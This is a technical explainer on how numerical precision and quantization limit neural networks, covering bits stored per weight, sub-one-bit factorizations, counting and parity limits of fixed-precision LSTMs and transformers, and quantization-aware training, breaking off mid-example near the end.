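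A cleverer construction could use fewer weights per cell, but the total would still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. There are 255^65,025 functions from two 8-bit inputs to an 8-bit output. By the counting argument, an architecture that can compute all of them needs at least 65,025 × log₂ 255 bits, or about 65 kilobytes. For the image, the same calculation gives more than 10¹⁸⁸⁷ bits. Networks that anyone could build, whether in float32 or int4, can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of the functions of such an image.

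If the function changes slowly and a little extra error is acceptable, one cell can cover many neighbouring inputs. Park and colleagues give a bound for this case too, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with d. Even with 20 cells along each input, the image would need 20⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁰²⁰, cells.

Yet a network with about 100,000 weights can classify handwritten digits at this resolution. The function it computes is far from arbitrary, since similar images mostly show the same digit and almost all possible images never occur. We can't tell from universality whether a 4-bit version of this classifier would need 100,000 weights or ten times as many.

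### Extra weights or extra bits

For functions of d variables with n bounded derivatives, Ding and colleagues prove that a low-bit network needs at most O(log⁵(1/ε)) times as many weights as an unquantized one to reach an error of ε, even if each weight can take only two values. The number of weights an unquantized network needs grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d/n), which is much faster than the logarithmic overhead as ε shrinks. Ding and colleagues think this partly explains why quantization works in practice.

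The explanation is weak at realistic accuracies. For an error of 1/1000, log₂(1/ε) is about 10 and its fifth power is about 100,000. With two inputs and one derivative, (1/ε)^(d/n) is a million, so the overhead is not negligible by comparison. The true overhead may be much smaller, because the fifth power allows for the possibility that the best full-precision network is smaller than any known one. The two-valued construction uses about log²(1/ε) × (1/ε)^(d/n) weights, which is about 100 times the leading term, again up to a constant.

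Engineers usually quantize a model by keeping its architecture and rounding its existing weights. *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the worst case of this procedure for ReLU networks with L layers whose parameters, taken together as one vector, have length at most r. Small changes in the parameters can grow by a factor of at least a constant times L × r^(L−1) at the output, and the upper bound has the same power of r. To guarantee a given error for every such network, rounding to the nearest grid point therefore needs a number of bits per weight that grows linearly with depth.

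A chain of ten units, each of which doubles its input, turns 1 into 1,024. If rounding shifts every weight by η, the output changes by about 10 × 2⁹ × η, or 5,120η. To keep the error below 0.01, the weights must be accurate to about 19 binary places. A chain of twenty units needs about 30 places for the same error.

*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives a matching positive result. For any network with bounded weights, a network of the same shape with L bits per weight, up to logarithmic factors, can approximate the original as closely as desired on a bounded region.

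These results describe the worst case. Language models with dozens of layers often work well with 4-bit weights, so their rounding errors evidently don't grow at the worst-case rate. The need for more bits also applies only to rounding a given network. Gonon and colleagues note that one could instead search directly for the best low-bit weights, although that would be harder to compute. Ding and colleagues avoid the need for more bits by using more weights.

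### How much information trained weights hold

The counting bound is an upper limit, and trained networks may stay well below it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how far below by training small language models on invented biographies. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A birth date has 12 × 28 × 200 possible values, which is about 16 bits. The birth city, university, major and employer bring the total to about 47 bits per person. They tested how accurately each model had learned the facts, calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored to reach that accuracy, and divided by its number of parameters.

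GPT-2-style models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, for several kinds of data. At that rate, the largest dataset, with 20 million people, would fill a model of roughly 470 million weights. The models reached 2 bits when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded the trained models with GPTQ, a post-training method that adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for rounding errors. The models kept their full 2 bits per parameter at int8 but only 0.7 at int4. The counting bound allows 4 bits per parameter at int4, so the loss came from how the models stored their facts and from the rounding method. A model trained at 4 bits from the start might keep more, but they did not test this.

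Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured raw memorization by training models on random sequences, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. The models, trained in bfloat16, had a capacity of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Retraining in float32, which uses 16 more bits per weight, raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

| Measurement | Storage bits per weight | Information per weight | Information per gigabyte of weights |
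|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, rounded to int8 (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 8 | 2 bits | 2.0 billion bits |
| Facts, rounded to int4 (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 4 | 0.7 bits | 1.4 billion bits |
| Random data, trained in bfloat16 (Morris and colleagues) | 16 | 3.51 bits | 1.8 billion bits |
| Random data, trained in float32 (Morris and colleagues) | 32 | 3.83 bits | 1.0 billion bits |

The last column compares formats at equal memory. An int4 model has twice as many weights per gigabyte as an int8 model, but in the experiment with facts this did not make up for its lower capacity per weight. For random data, bfloat16 stores almost twice as much per gigabyte as float32.

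Allen-Zhu and Li count knowledge that a model can use to answer questions, while Morris and colleagues count everything it memorizes, so the table doesn't show that random data are easier to store than facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the sizes of closed models from their factual knowledge, treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

These measurements, together with the counting bound, limit how far a full model can be compressed. If a model has stored 3.5 bits of random data per weight, no method can reduce it to 3 bits per weight without losing some of the data, because the smaller file has too few settings to distinguish all the datasets the model might have memorized. Likewise, a model full of facts must lose some of them when compressed below 2 bits per weight. If a language model performs just as well on tests after such compression,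 either it was not full or the lost information did not affect the tests. A low-bit model can also recover the capacity by having more weights, which a later section discusses as effective parameter count.

### Less than one bit per weight

A weight with two possible values takes one bit when stored individually. *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gets the average below one bit per weight by replacing each large weight matrix in a language model with the product of two thin matrices whose entries are all 1 or −1, along with a few 16-bit scales.

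Suppose the entry in row i and column j of a 4-by-4 matrix is uᵢ × vⱼ, where every uᵢ and vⱼ is 1 or −1. Eight signs then determine all sixteen entries, so the matrix needs half a bit per entry instead of one. However, the entries are no longer independent. Sixteen free signs allow 65,536 matrices, but these products give only 128 of them, since flipping all eight signs leaves every entry unchanged.

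Lee and colleagues add together r products of this kind, and r is called the rank. The entry in row i and column j is

hᵢ × gⱼ × (ℓ₁Uᵢ₁Vⱼ₁ + … + ℓᵣUᵢᵣVⱼᵣ),

where U and V hold the signs and h, g and ℓ are the scales for the rows, the columns and the r products. In Llama2-7B, the matrices that produce the attention cache have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. At the most extreme setting, r is 192. The two sign matrices then take 2 × 4,096 × 192 bits, or about 1.57 million, and the 8,384 scales take another 134,000. The total is 1.71 million bits, or 0.10 bits per entry. Lee and colleagues actually divide the products between two groups, the second of which starts out as a correction to the first. This duplicates the row and column scales and adds less than 0.01 bits per entry.

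This does not conflict with Zhang's proposed minimum of 1.58 bits for a single entry, because the reconstructed entries have many more than three possible values. Even if all 192 ℓ scales were equal, the sum in the formula could take 193 values. The average falls below one bit only because the entries share their signs.

The counting bound still limits what a network can store after compression. The compressed layers of Llama2-7B originally had about 6.5 billion weights. If each weight held 2 bits of facts, the layers would contain 13 billion bits of facts. Compressed to 0.1 bits per original weight, they have about 650 million bits, so they could keep at most 5% of that information.

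The measured losses are large. Lee and colleagues factorize the original matrices, then use quantization-aware training with the original model's outputs as the target. In their tests on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Llama2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rises from 5.47 in 16-bit precision to 9.08 at 1 bit per weight, 12.00 at 0.3 and 15.92 at 0.1. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the model's predictions, which is about 4.0 for the most compressed model and 2.5 for the original.

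On seven multiple-choice tests, compressing the model to 0.3 bits per weight lowers the average score from 63.0% to 45.2%. Guessing would score about 36%, since questions have two answer choices in three of the tests and generally four in the others. The compressed model keeps about a third of the original's advantage over guessing.

The quoted bit width also overstates the memory savings. Going from 16 bits to 0.1 should make a model 160 times smaller, but Llama2-7B becomes only 21 times smaller, shrinking from 13.49 to 0.63 gigabytes. Lee and colleagues keep the tables that convert tokens to vectors, and vectors back to token scores, in 16-bit precision. Those tables take up about 0.52 gigabytes, most of what remains.

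At a full bit per weight, LittleBit's factorization does worse than OneBit, which stores one sign for each original weight. On Llama2-7B, LittleBit reaches a perplexity of 9.08 and OneBit reaches 8.36. *LittleBit-2* (2026) attributes the weakness of such factorizations to the shape of the vectors they round. Factorizing a trained matrix tends to produce vectors with a few large entries and many small ones, which signs represent badly. For example, the closest multiple of a sign vector to (1, 0, 0, 0) captures only a quarter of its squared length, while (½, ½, ½, ½) is exactly half of the sign vector (1, 1, 1, 1). The paper proposes applying the same rotation to both factors before taking signs, which leaves the product of the unrounded factors unchanged but can make their entries more even in size.

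## What fixed precision rules out on long inputs

Universal representation concerns networks with a fixed number of inputs, but a language model reads texts of many lengths. If the texts get longer while each number in the network keeps the same few bits, networks of reasonable size can no longer do some simple tasks, such as counting.

### Counting with a fixed set of states

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. Suppose the network should accept only strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. If its state is a single 4-bit number, it has at most 16 states. The strings of one to seventeen a's cannot all lead to different states, so two of them, perhaps those with five and nine a's, must lead to the same one. The network then treats those two strings alike,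 so if it accepts five a's followed by five b's, it also wrongly accepts nine a's followed by five b's.

More bits delay this collision but never prevent it. A state of ten float32 numbers has up to 2³²⁰ values, which is enough for any practical input length. The network's ability to step through its states in an orderly way then matters more than the number of states.

Whether a recurrent network with fixed precision can check that a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's depends on the network's design, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) showed in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. The LSTM, a common design, updates a memory cell c to f × c + i × u, where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed change u lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, and u is 1 for every a and −1 for every b, the cell counts up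 and then down, and it ends at 0 if the numbers match. A simple recurrent network with ReLU can also count, by keeping one total for a's and another for b's.

The GRU, a relative of the LSTM, has a single gate z in this position and updates its state h to z × h + (1 − z) × u. This is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so the state stays in that range. A simple tanh network also keeps its state in this range. Both networks could still count in ever smaller steps, for instance by halving a number at each symbol, but a GRU would have to hold its gate at exactly 1/2 to do this. The LSTM's counter needs gates only at their extremes, which are much easier to reach and hold.

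Weiss and colleagues trained small LSTMs and GRUs to recognize strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, using up to 100 of each. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to 256 of each. The GRU failed within its training range, accepting one b too many whenever there were more than 38 a's. On random test strings whose two counts differed by at most four, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

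The LSTM's eventual errors came from gates that were not quite at their extremes. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After 100 a's it is at 99, and it needs about 101 b's to return to 0.

Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues found the same ranking on balanced parentheses, where the count goes up and down many times (*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, 2019). They trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. The median accuracy over ten runs was 100% for LSTMs, 84.38% for GRUs and 7.19% for tanh networks.

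The LSTM's counting is "unbounded", as Weiss and colleagues call it, only if the cell can keep growing. A counter that goes up by 1 stops at 16,777,216 in float32 and at 16 in E4M3. With fixed precision, an LSTM also has finitely many states.

*Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) points to a limit that can apply much sooner. The rest of an LSTM usually receives the tanh of the cell, not the cell itself. In float32, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to 1, so the rest of the network can't distinguish a count of 10 from a count of 11. It can still distinguish zero from nonzero counts, since tanh(0) and tanh(1) are far apart. Dave and colleagues also warn that easy test examples can hide a broken counter. If every wrong string is badly unbalanced, a network can reject them all without an exact count.

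### Attention weights that round to zero

A transformer computes vectors for every token rather than compressing the text into a fixed list of numbers, so the collision argument does not apply to it. Fixed precision instead limits its attention, which averages those vectors using weights that add up to 1. If a token attends equally to n others, each gets a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough.

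| Format | Count at which adding 1 has no effect | Equal attention weights round to zero beyond |
|---|---|---|
| int8 | 127 (scale 1) | about 254 tokens (scale 1/127) |
| float8, E4M3 | 16 | about 1,024 tokens |
| bfloat16 | 256 | about 10⁴⁰ tokens |
| float32 | 16,777,216 | about 10⁴⁵ tokens |

The counts in the middle column apply when the running sum is in the same format as the terms. With 32-bit sums, the limit on counting is much higher.

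Theorists distinguish constant precision from logarithmic precision, as defined in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang et al., 2024). A constant-precision transformer stores every internal value in a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. In a logarithmic-precision transformer, the number of bits per value may grow with the logarithm of the input length. A count up to n takes about log₂ n bits, so logarithmic precision is just enough to store a count in one number.

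### Circuits of constant depth

The limits of constant precision come from the theory of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. AC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length and whose depth, the longest path from input to output, stays constant. An AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. TC0 is the larger class that results from also allowing majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1.

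An AC0 circuit can check whether at least three of 100 bits are 1 with one AND gate for each of the 161,700 sets of three bits and one OR gate to combine them. Checking for at least fifty ones in the same way would take about 10²⁹ AND gates. Smaller circuits exist, but Razborov and Smolensky proved in 1987 that no AC0 circuits, which have constant depth and polynomial size, compute majority for all input lengths.

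Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that constant-precision transformers of bounded depth and polynomial size can solve only problems in AC0. For intuition, suppose a sum of zeros and ones is clipped at 3. Finding its value only requires checking whether at least one, two or three of the terms are 1, which AND and OR gates can do. The clipped sum is the same for every count of 3 or more, so on long inputs it can't determine whether most of the terms are 1.

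### Majority hidden in arithmetic

Feng and colleagues use this bound to show that constant-precision transformers must be very large to add long lists of numbers. Their proof is a reduction showing that a network able to add such lists could also compute majority. A simplified version follows.

1. Take 999 bits and add them up as if they were ordinary numbers, along with the number 500.
2. The total lies between 500 and 1,499. It reaches 1,000 exactly when at least 500 of the bits are 1, which is a majority.
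3. Suppose the model writes numbers in tokens of up to three digits, as many language models do. A total of 1,000 or more then starts with the token 1, while a smaller total is a single token between 500 and 999. The first token of the answer therefore gives the majority.
4. Longer lists work the same way, with 999,999 bits and the number 500,000, and so on.

A constant-precision transformer of bounded depth and polynomial size cannot add arbitrarily long lists of numbers, because one that could would also be able to compute majority, which is impossible for such a model. Feng and colleagues' proof uses only two-digit numbers. As published, it leaves no room for the extra numbers in some cases, such as four bits in binary, but a longer list fixes this.

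Multiplication also requires counting. For example, the ones in the bits 1, 0, 1 can be counted by writing the bits with zeros between them, as 10001, and multiplying by 10101. The product is 101020101, which splits into pairs of digits from the right as 1 01 02 01 01, and the middle pair is the number of ones. Feng and colleagues define the task as producing only the last digits of a product, so that the answer can start at the middle. This matters because the AC0 bound applies to a single output token, and later tokens can build on earlier ones.

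Adding two numbers avoids the limit because it doesn't require counting. In 365 + 637, the units add up to 12 and produce a carry. The tens add up to 9, so they pass the carry on to the hundreds. In general, a carry reaches a column if some lower column adds up to at least 10 and every column in between adds up to at least 9. AND and OR gates can check this condition.

Coarse rounding helps Feng and colleagues construct a constant-precision transformer for this task. In a fixed-point format with steps of 0.25 and a maximum of 3.75, e^−3.75 is about 0.02 and rounds to 0, so irrelevant tokens get a weight of exactly zero. This rounding makes looking up a few particular tokens more exact, though it ruins an average over many tokens.

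Logarithmic precision makes adding a list easy. For 95 + 87 + 68, the units add up to 20 and the tens to 23. Carrying 2 from the units makes the tens 25, and the answer is 250. The method works as long as one internal value can hold a column's total. With 999 numbers a column can reach 8,991, which takes 14 bits, and with a million numbers it takes 24. The sizes that Feng and colleagues prove sufficient or necessary, for transformers of constant depth, are:

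| Task | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two n-digit numbers | width of about n² is enough | constant width is enough |
| Add k numbers of n digits | width must grow faster than any polynomial | constant width is enough |
| Multiply two n-digit numbers | width must grow faster than any polynomial | width of about n² is enough |

Logarithmic-precision transformers of bounded depth and polynomial size have a limit too. They can solve only problems in TC0.

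### How long is long?

These results describe how circuit size grows with input length, so they don't give a specific length at which an int4 model must fail. Extra depth can also greatly reduce the number of gates needed. Parity, or whether the number of ones is even, is another problem outside AC0. But a circuit can compute the parity of 1,000 bits by splitting them into 100 blocks of ten, finding each block's parity, then repeating this on the 100 results and on the ten that remain. Each block takes 512 AND gates, one for each pattern with an odd number of ones, and an OR gate. The 111 blocks need about 57,000 gates, not counting NOT gates.

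For a million bits, the same three levels would need blocks of 100 bits, with 2⁹⁹ AND gates each. Six levels would bring the blocks back to ten bits. The theorem doesn't allow for extra levels, because it applies to circuits whose depth stays fixed while the input length grows without limit. A real model has a fixed depth but also a maximum input length, and with dozens of layers it may be deep enough for every input it can receive.

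The division between constant and logarithmic precision is also a matter of convention, since every actual format has a fixed number of bits. Feng and colleagues treat float32 as logarithmic, because counting to 100,000 takes only 17 bits, and they treat int4, int8 and float8 as constant. Their experiments use bfloat16 as the low-precision format in one comparison and as the standard-precision format in the other.

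### Arithmetic experiments

In the first comparison, Feng and colleagues trained transformers with 3 and 5 layers from scratch, in float32 and in bfloat16. They generated about 51 million training problems for each task and required exact answers. For sums of two numbers with up to 32 digits, accuracy stayed above 98% in float32 and above 94% in bfloat16. For sums of three binary numbers, bfloat16 accuracy fell sharply between 7 and 10 digits, while float32 accuracy stayed near 100%. For products of binary numbers, bfloat16 accuracy fell sharply at 13 digits.

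The result for three numbers does not test the theorem about adding lists, because the theorem concerns lists that get longer. Here the list always had three numbers, and only the numbers got longer. Adding three numbers takes two additions in a row, each in AC0, so a constant-precision transformer of polynomial size can do it.

Counts too large for the format do not explain the failures either. Bfloat16 can count to 256, while three binary digits add up to at most 3, and a column in the product of two 13-digit binary numbers adds up to at most 13 before carries.

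The training process is another possible explanation. The learning rate was 0.001, and with the optimizer used, an early update to a weight is often about that large. Bfloat16 values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If the weights themselves were stored in bfloat16 during training, an update of 0.001 to a weight of 0.6 would be lost to rounding, as in the XOR example in the first section.

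In the second comparison, Feng and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B Instruct in bfloat16 and in an int4 version quantized after training with AWQ. On sums of three decimal numbers with up to nine digits each, rounding to int4 lowered accuracy by nearly 20% as the numbers got longer. It also lowered accuracy on the other tasks. Fine-tuning on arithmetic did not close the gap, and in some cases the fine-tuned int4 model was no better than the bfloat16 model without fine-tuning.

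The theorem does not explain these drops, because it limits the precision of internal values and AWQ rounds only the weights. The activations stay in 16 bits or more, so the internal values have the same precision in both versions. Rounding the weights while keeping the activations precise is a much milder restriction, since Ding and colleagues showed that even two weight values are enough if the network has more weights.

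The task was also hard for models at any precision, so failing at this kind of arithmetic is not a sign of low precision. The prompt told the model to answer without intermediate steps. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, for reference, and it got only 4.1% of five-digit products right.

### A logic with only a past

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) describes exactly which sets of strings a fixed-precision transformer can recognize. The transformer uses ordinary softmax attention, and each token attends only to the tokens before it. The basic version has no position encodings, which tell a model where each token is in the text.

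They prove that such transformers are equivalent to a simple logic. Its statements are about a position in the string, and there are three ways to make them. One can state which symbol is at the position, combine statements with "and" and "not", or state that something was true at some earlier position. The statement that decides whether to accept a string is made from just after its end. For example:

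- A string contains an a if, at some earlier position, the symbol is a.
- A string contains an a with a b somewhere after it if, at some earlier position, the symbol is b and, at some position before that one, it is a.
- A string starts with b if, at some earlier position, the symbol is b and no position comes before it.

The logic cannot express that a string ends with b, because it can refer to some earlier position but not to the nearest one. It also cannot express parity, meaning whether the number of b's is even or odd. Equivalently, the logic can express exactly what a finite-state machine can check without ever returning to a state it has left. Such a machine can check the first symbol because its output is fixed once that symbol is read. Checking the last symbol would require changing the output whenever a b follows another symbol or another symbol follows a b, and parity would require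 switching between "even" and "odd" at every b.

Softmax weights add up to 1, and at fixed precision each nonzero weight is at least as large as the smallest positive number in the format, so only a limited number of weights can be nonzero, however long the input is. Attention can therefore count how often something occurs only up to a fixed limit.

To prove the other direction, Li and Cotterell show that two layers of attention can always check whether something happened earlier, even if it happened so often that every weight rounds to zero. The table shows this for a string with a's at positions 1, 3 and 5, in a format so coarse that a weight of 1/2 rounds to zero.

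| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the symbol a? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer: was there an a earlier? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are both rows above 1? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer: was the row above 1 earlier? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is either layer 1? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer gives the wrong answer at positions 4 and 5, where two earlier a's get weights of 1/2 each. The third row marks only a limited number of positions, because the first layer's answer becomes 0 once there are too many a's. The second layer can therefore safely attend to the marked positions, and combining the layers gives the right answer everywhere.

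Most deployed models have position encodings. Li and Cotterell show that these add statements about positions to the logic. If the encoding identifies the previous token, for example, the logic can then express "ends with b". Models of bounded depth and polynomial size still cannot compute parity at constant precision, because the AC0 bound also covers models with position encodings.

### Training on 40 symbols and testing on 500

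Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers without position encodings on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They trained LSTMs on the same tasks for comparison. They ran each task 15 times, using five random seeds with each of three learning rates. The table gives the best run's accuracy on some of the tasks.

| Strings to accept | Expressible in the logic? | Transformer | LSTM |
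|---|---|---|---|
| Start with b | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Contain an a with a b somewhere after it | yes | 100% | 100% |
| End with b | no | 64.8% | 100% |
| Consist of repetitions of ab | no | 87.7% | 100% |
| Have as many b's as a's, with all a's first | no | 83.3% | 100% |
| Have an even number of b's (parity) | no | 52.1% | 100% |

The theory correctly predicted which of the twelve tasks the transformers would solve. The LSTMs' results show that the training data were sufficient, although the LSTMs averaged only 86.9% over all runs on matching a's and b's. The wrong strings in that task were missing only one a or b, so it is the kind of strict test that Dave and colleagues recommend.

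However, these failures do not show that rounding limited the models. Li and Cotterell ran the experiments in float32 and note that the strings were short enough for the models to attend to every token without any attention weight rounding to zero. They take the match between the experiments and the theory as evidence that transformers have no more power in practice than the theory allows. But the theorem covers strings of every length, and there is a float32 transformer that computes parity on strings of up to 500 symbols.

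One way to build it is to let the last position attend equally to the first position and to every b. If m b's follow the first position, that position gets a weight of 1/(m + 1). For m up to 499, these weights are at least four millionths apart, which is far more than float32's rounding error for numbers of that size. A feed-forward layer with about one unit for each possible count can then map the weight to "even" or "odd", and another unit can correct for the first symbol.

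Training did not find this network, and strings of up to 40 symbols do little to favor it. The feed-forward layer needs new units for each additional count, and shorter strings never use those units. Networks for tasks definable in the logic can use the same few units at every length. This difference, rather than numerical precision, may separate the tasks transformers learned from the ones they did not. An LSTM needs only two states for parity at any length.

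The theorem also assigns the same logic to transformers in every fixed-precision format, so it alone cannot explain why a model does worse after it is rounded from float32 to int4. Li and Cotterell count float32 as fixed precision, while Feng and colleagues count it as logarithmic precision. The second description fits better for counting tokens in texts of up to a few million tokens, because float32 can count that far exactly.

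### Writing out the steps

Every limit on transformers so far applies to models that answer without writing intermediate steps. Li, Liu and colleagues, who proved the AC0 bound, also proved that writing such steps removes it. A constant-precision, constant-depth transformer that first writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Its vectors need to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

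Each written token can hold the result of one gate, and the model looks up that result when a later gate uses it. For the parity of 1,000 bits, the model can go through the bits in order and write "even" or "odd" after each one. Each step depends only on the last word written and the next bit. The vectors have to grow with the input because the model must keep track of its place. Storing one of 1,000 positions takes ten bits, which fit into ten low-precision numbers but not into one 4-bit number.

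To add 95 + 87 + 68, the model writes the partial sums 182 and then 250. Each step adds only two numbers, and Feng and colleagues' construction shows that constant precision is enough for that. Because tokens are exact, small numerical errors inside a step disappear as long as the model picks the right token. Nothing removed such errors in the LSTM counter that went up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. If the model picks a wrong token, though, it stays in the text and later steps build on it.

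Writing out partial sums takes more time. Adding 1,000 three-digit numbers requires 999 of them, each up to two tokens long, or about 2,000 extra tokens. The prompt in the Llama experiment did not allow this, so the accuracy lost at int4 does not show how the same model would do with this method.

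## Whether training finds the low-bit solutions that exist

Most of the existence proofs above write down a network's weights directly. Training starts from other weights and adjusts them using only examples and gradients. Rounding can interfere with this by erasing small gradient updates or by making the gradients themselves zero.

### Updates that vanish

Rounding in a coarse format can erase a small update. In bfloat16, the nearest numbers on either side of 1 are 0.9961 and 1.0078, so a weight of 1 stays at 1 after an update of 0.001 in either direction.

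The rounding error in an update depends on the size of the weight. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bfloat16 values are about 0.00195 apart. An update of 0.001 is slightly more than half of that, so it rounds up to a full step, almost twice the intended size. For a weight near 0.1, the update comes out as 0.00098, which is nearly right. With updates of this size, training would leave large weights unchanged, make updates to medium ones too large, and update small ones almost correctly. Engineers therefore often keep the weights in float32 during training, even when the network computes in bfloat16.

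Storing the weights at high precision preserves small updates, but if the network computes with a rounded copy, the exact derivative of the loss with respect to the stored weights is still zero almost everywhere.

### The QAT loop

QAT avoids both problems. It rounds the latent weights, runs the network on the rounded values, and applies the resulting gradient to the latent weights as if the rounding had not happened.

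Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of two inputs, with weights w₁ and w₂. Both inputs are 1, and the output should be 0.8. The quantization grid is the whole numbers, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. Full-precision training ended at weights of 0.45 and 0.35, which give exactly 0.8. Since both inputs are 1, the gradient for each weight equals the error.

| Step | Latent weights | Rounded weights | Output | Error | Change to each latent weight |
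|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45, 0.35 | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.8 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 0.53, 0.43 | 1, 0 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.41 | 1, 0 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.49, 0.39 | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.8 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.57, 0.47 | 1, 0 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.02 |

Rounding the trained weights gives (0, 0) and a loss of 0.32. More full-precision training would not help, because the full-precision error is already zero. QAT finds (1, 0), which has a loss of 0.02, the lowest possible with whole-number weights.

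Meanwhile, the latent weights get worse. They started out perfect, but at step 4 they would output 1.04 if used directly. They keep a running total of the gradients, and the deployed network never uses them.

The run also never converges. From step 4 on, it repeats a cycle of four steps at (1, 0) and one at (0, 0). A smaller learning rate lengthens the cycle but keeps the ratio at about four to one, so an engineer who stops at the wrong step still deploys the bad weights.

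Latent weights can also lose updates. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Shadow Weights*) counted how often the rounded weights changed during QAT of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model. With bfloat16 latent weights, the changes almost stopped late in training, when the learning rate was low, although the gradients still implied some. This did not happen with float32 latent weights.

### Why the high-precision copy matters

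Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average, also preserves small updates, and it needs no latent weights. In *Training Quantized Nets*, Li, De and colleagues (2017) compared three methods: latent weights, stochastic rounding, and rounding to the nearest value after every update. They trained image classifiers with binary weights in the convolutional layers, which make up most of such networks. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

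| Training method | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-56) | ImageNet (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 8.10% | 36.04% |
| Binary, with latent weights | 8.83% | 52.11% |
| Binary, stochastic rounding with large batches | 19.84% | 77.68% |
| Binary, stochastic rounding | 26.49% | 88.86% |
| Binary, rounding to nearest | 33.56% | 91.07% |

In one CIFAR-10 network trained with rounding to nearest, none of the convolutional weights ever changed. The network still classified 78% of the test images correctly, presumably because its final layers, which stayed in full precision, learned to use the fixed random filters.

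Stochastic rounding does move the weights, but too often in the wrong direction. Suppose a weight sits on a grid with steps of 1, and its gradient is 3 on half the training batches and −1 on the other half. The average gradient is 1, so the weight should go down. At a learning rate of 0.1, the proposed updates are −0.3 and +0.1, which stochastic rounding turns into a full step down with probability 0.3 or a full step up with probability 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01. The weight moves a tenth as often, but a quarter of its moves still go the wrong way.

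A latent weight averages out the noise. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, it has moved down by about 1, give or take 0.2, so the rounded weight almost certainly ends up lower. Ordinary training averages out noise in the same way, so it can explore at a high learning rate and then settle into a minimum at a low one. Li, De and colleagues proved that stochastic rounding has no such settling phase. As the learning rate shrinks, the long-run share of time that the weights spend at each grid setting approaches a fixed distribution, which gives every setting some probability, including bad ones.

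If noise is the problem, larger batches should help, because they average the gradient over more examples before the rounding. Increasing the batch size did help, up to 1,024 images, though the latent-weight method still performed much better. The share of weights that changed sign also fits this explanation. With stochastic rounding, nearly 40% of the weights ended with a different sign than they started with, close to the 50% that random signs would give. With the latent-weight method, the share never exceeded 20%.

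Li, De and colleagues also claim that on quadratic losses the latent weights converge to the exact minimum, whichever kind of rounding the method uses. This can't be right for rounding to nearest, the usual choice. If a single weight has its minimum at 0.3 and is rounded to whole numbers, then when the latent weight is at 0.3, the rounded weight is 0 and the gradient pushes the latent weight up. Above 0.5, the rounded weight is 1 and the gradient pushes the latent weight down, so it hovers around 0.5. The time average of the rounded weight is 0.3, since it spends 70% of the time at 0 and 30% at 1, but a deployed model has to use a fixed value of either 0 or 1.

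### Two accounts of why QAT works

The straight-through estimator works even though its derivative is wrong. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (Li, Ma and Cui, 2026) offers an explanation based on the shape of the loss around the trained weights, which it compares to a river valley. The loss changes slowly along the river. On either side of the river is a flat strip, called the basin, and beyond it the valley walls rise steeply.

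Better post-training methods such as GPTQ choose the rounded weights by approximating the loss with a quadratic function, whose curvature they estimate at the trained weights. A two-weight version of Li, Ma and Cui's example shows how this can go wrong. Let t be a point's position along the river and z its signed distance from the river. The loss is ½(t + 0.3)², plus 5(|z| − 0.5)² where |z| > 0.5. The river runs at 30 degrees to the grid and passes through the grid point (1, 0).

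| Grid point | Position t | Distance z | Loss by the quadratic approximation | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| (0, 1) | −0.37 | 1.37 | 0.002 | 3.75 |

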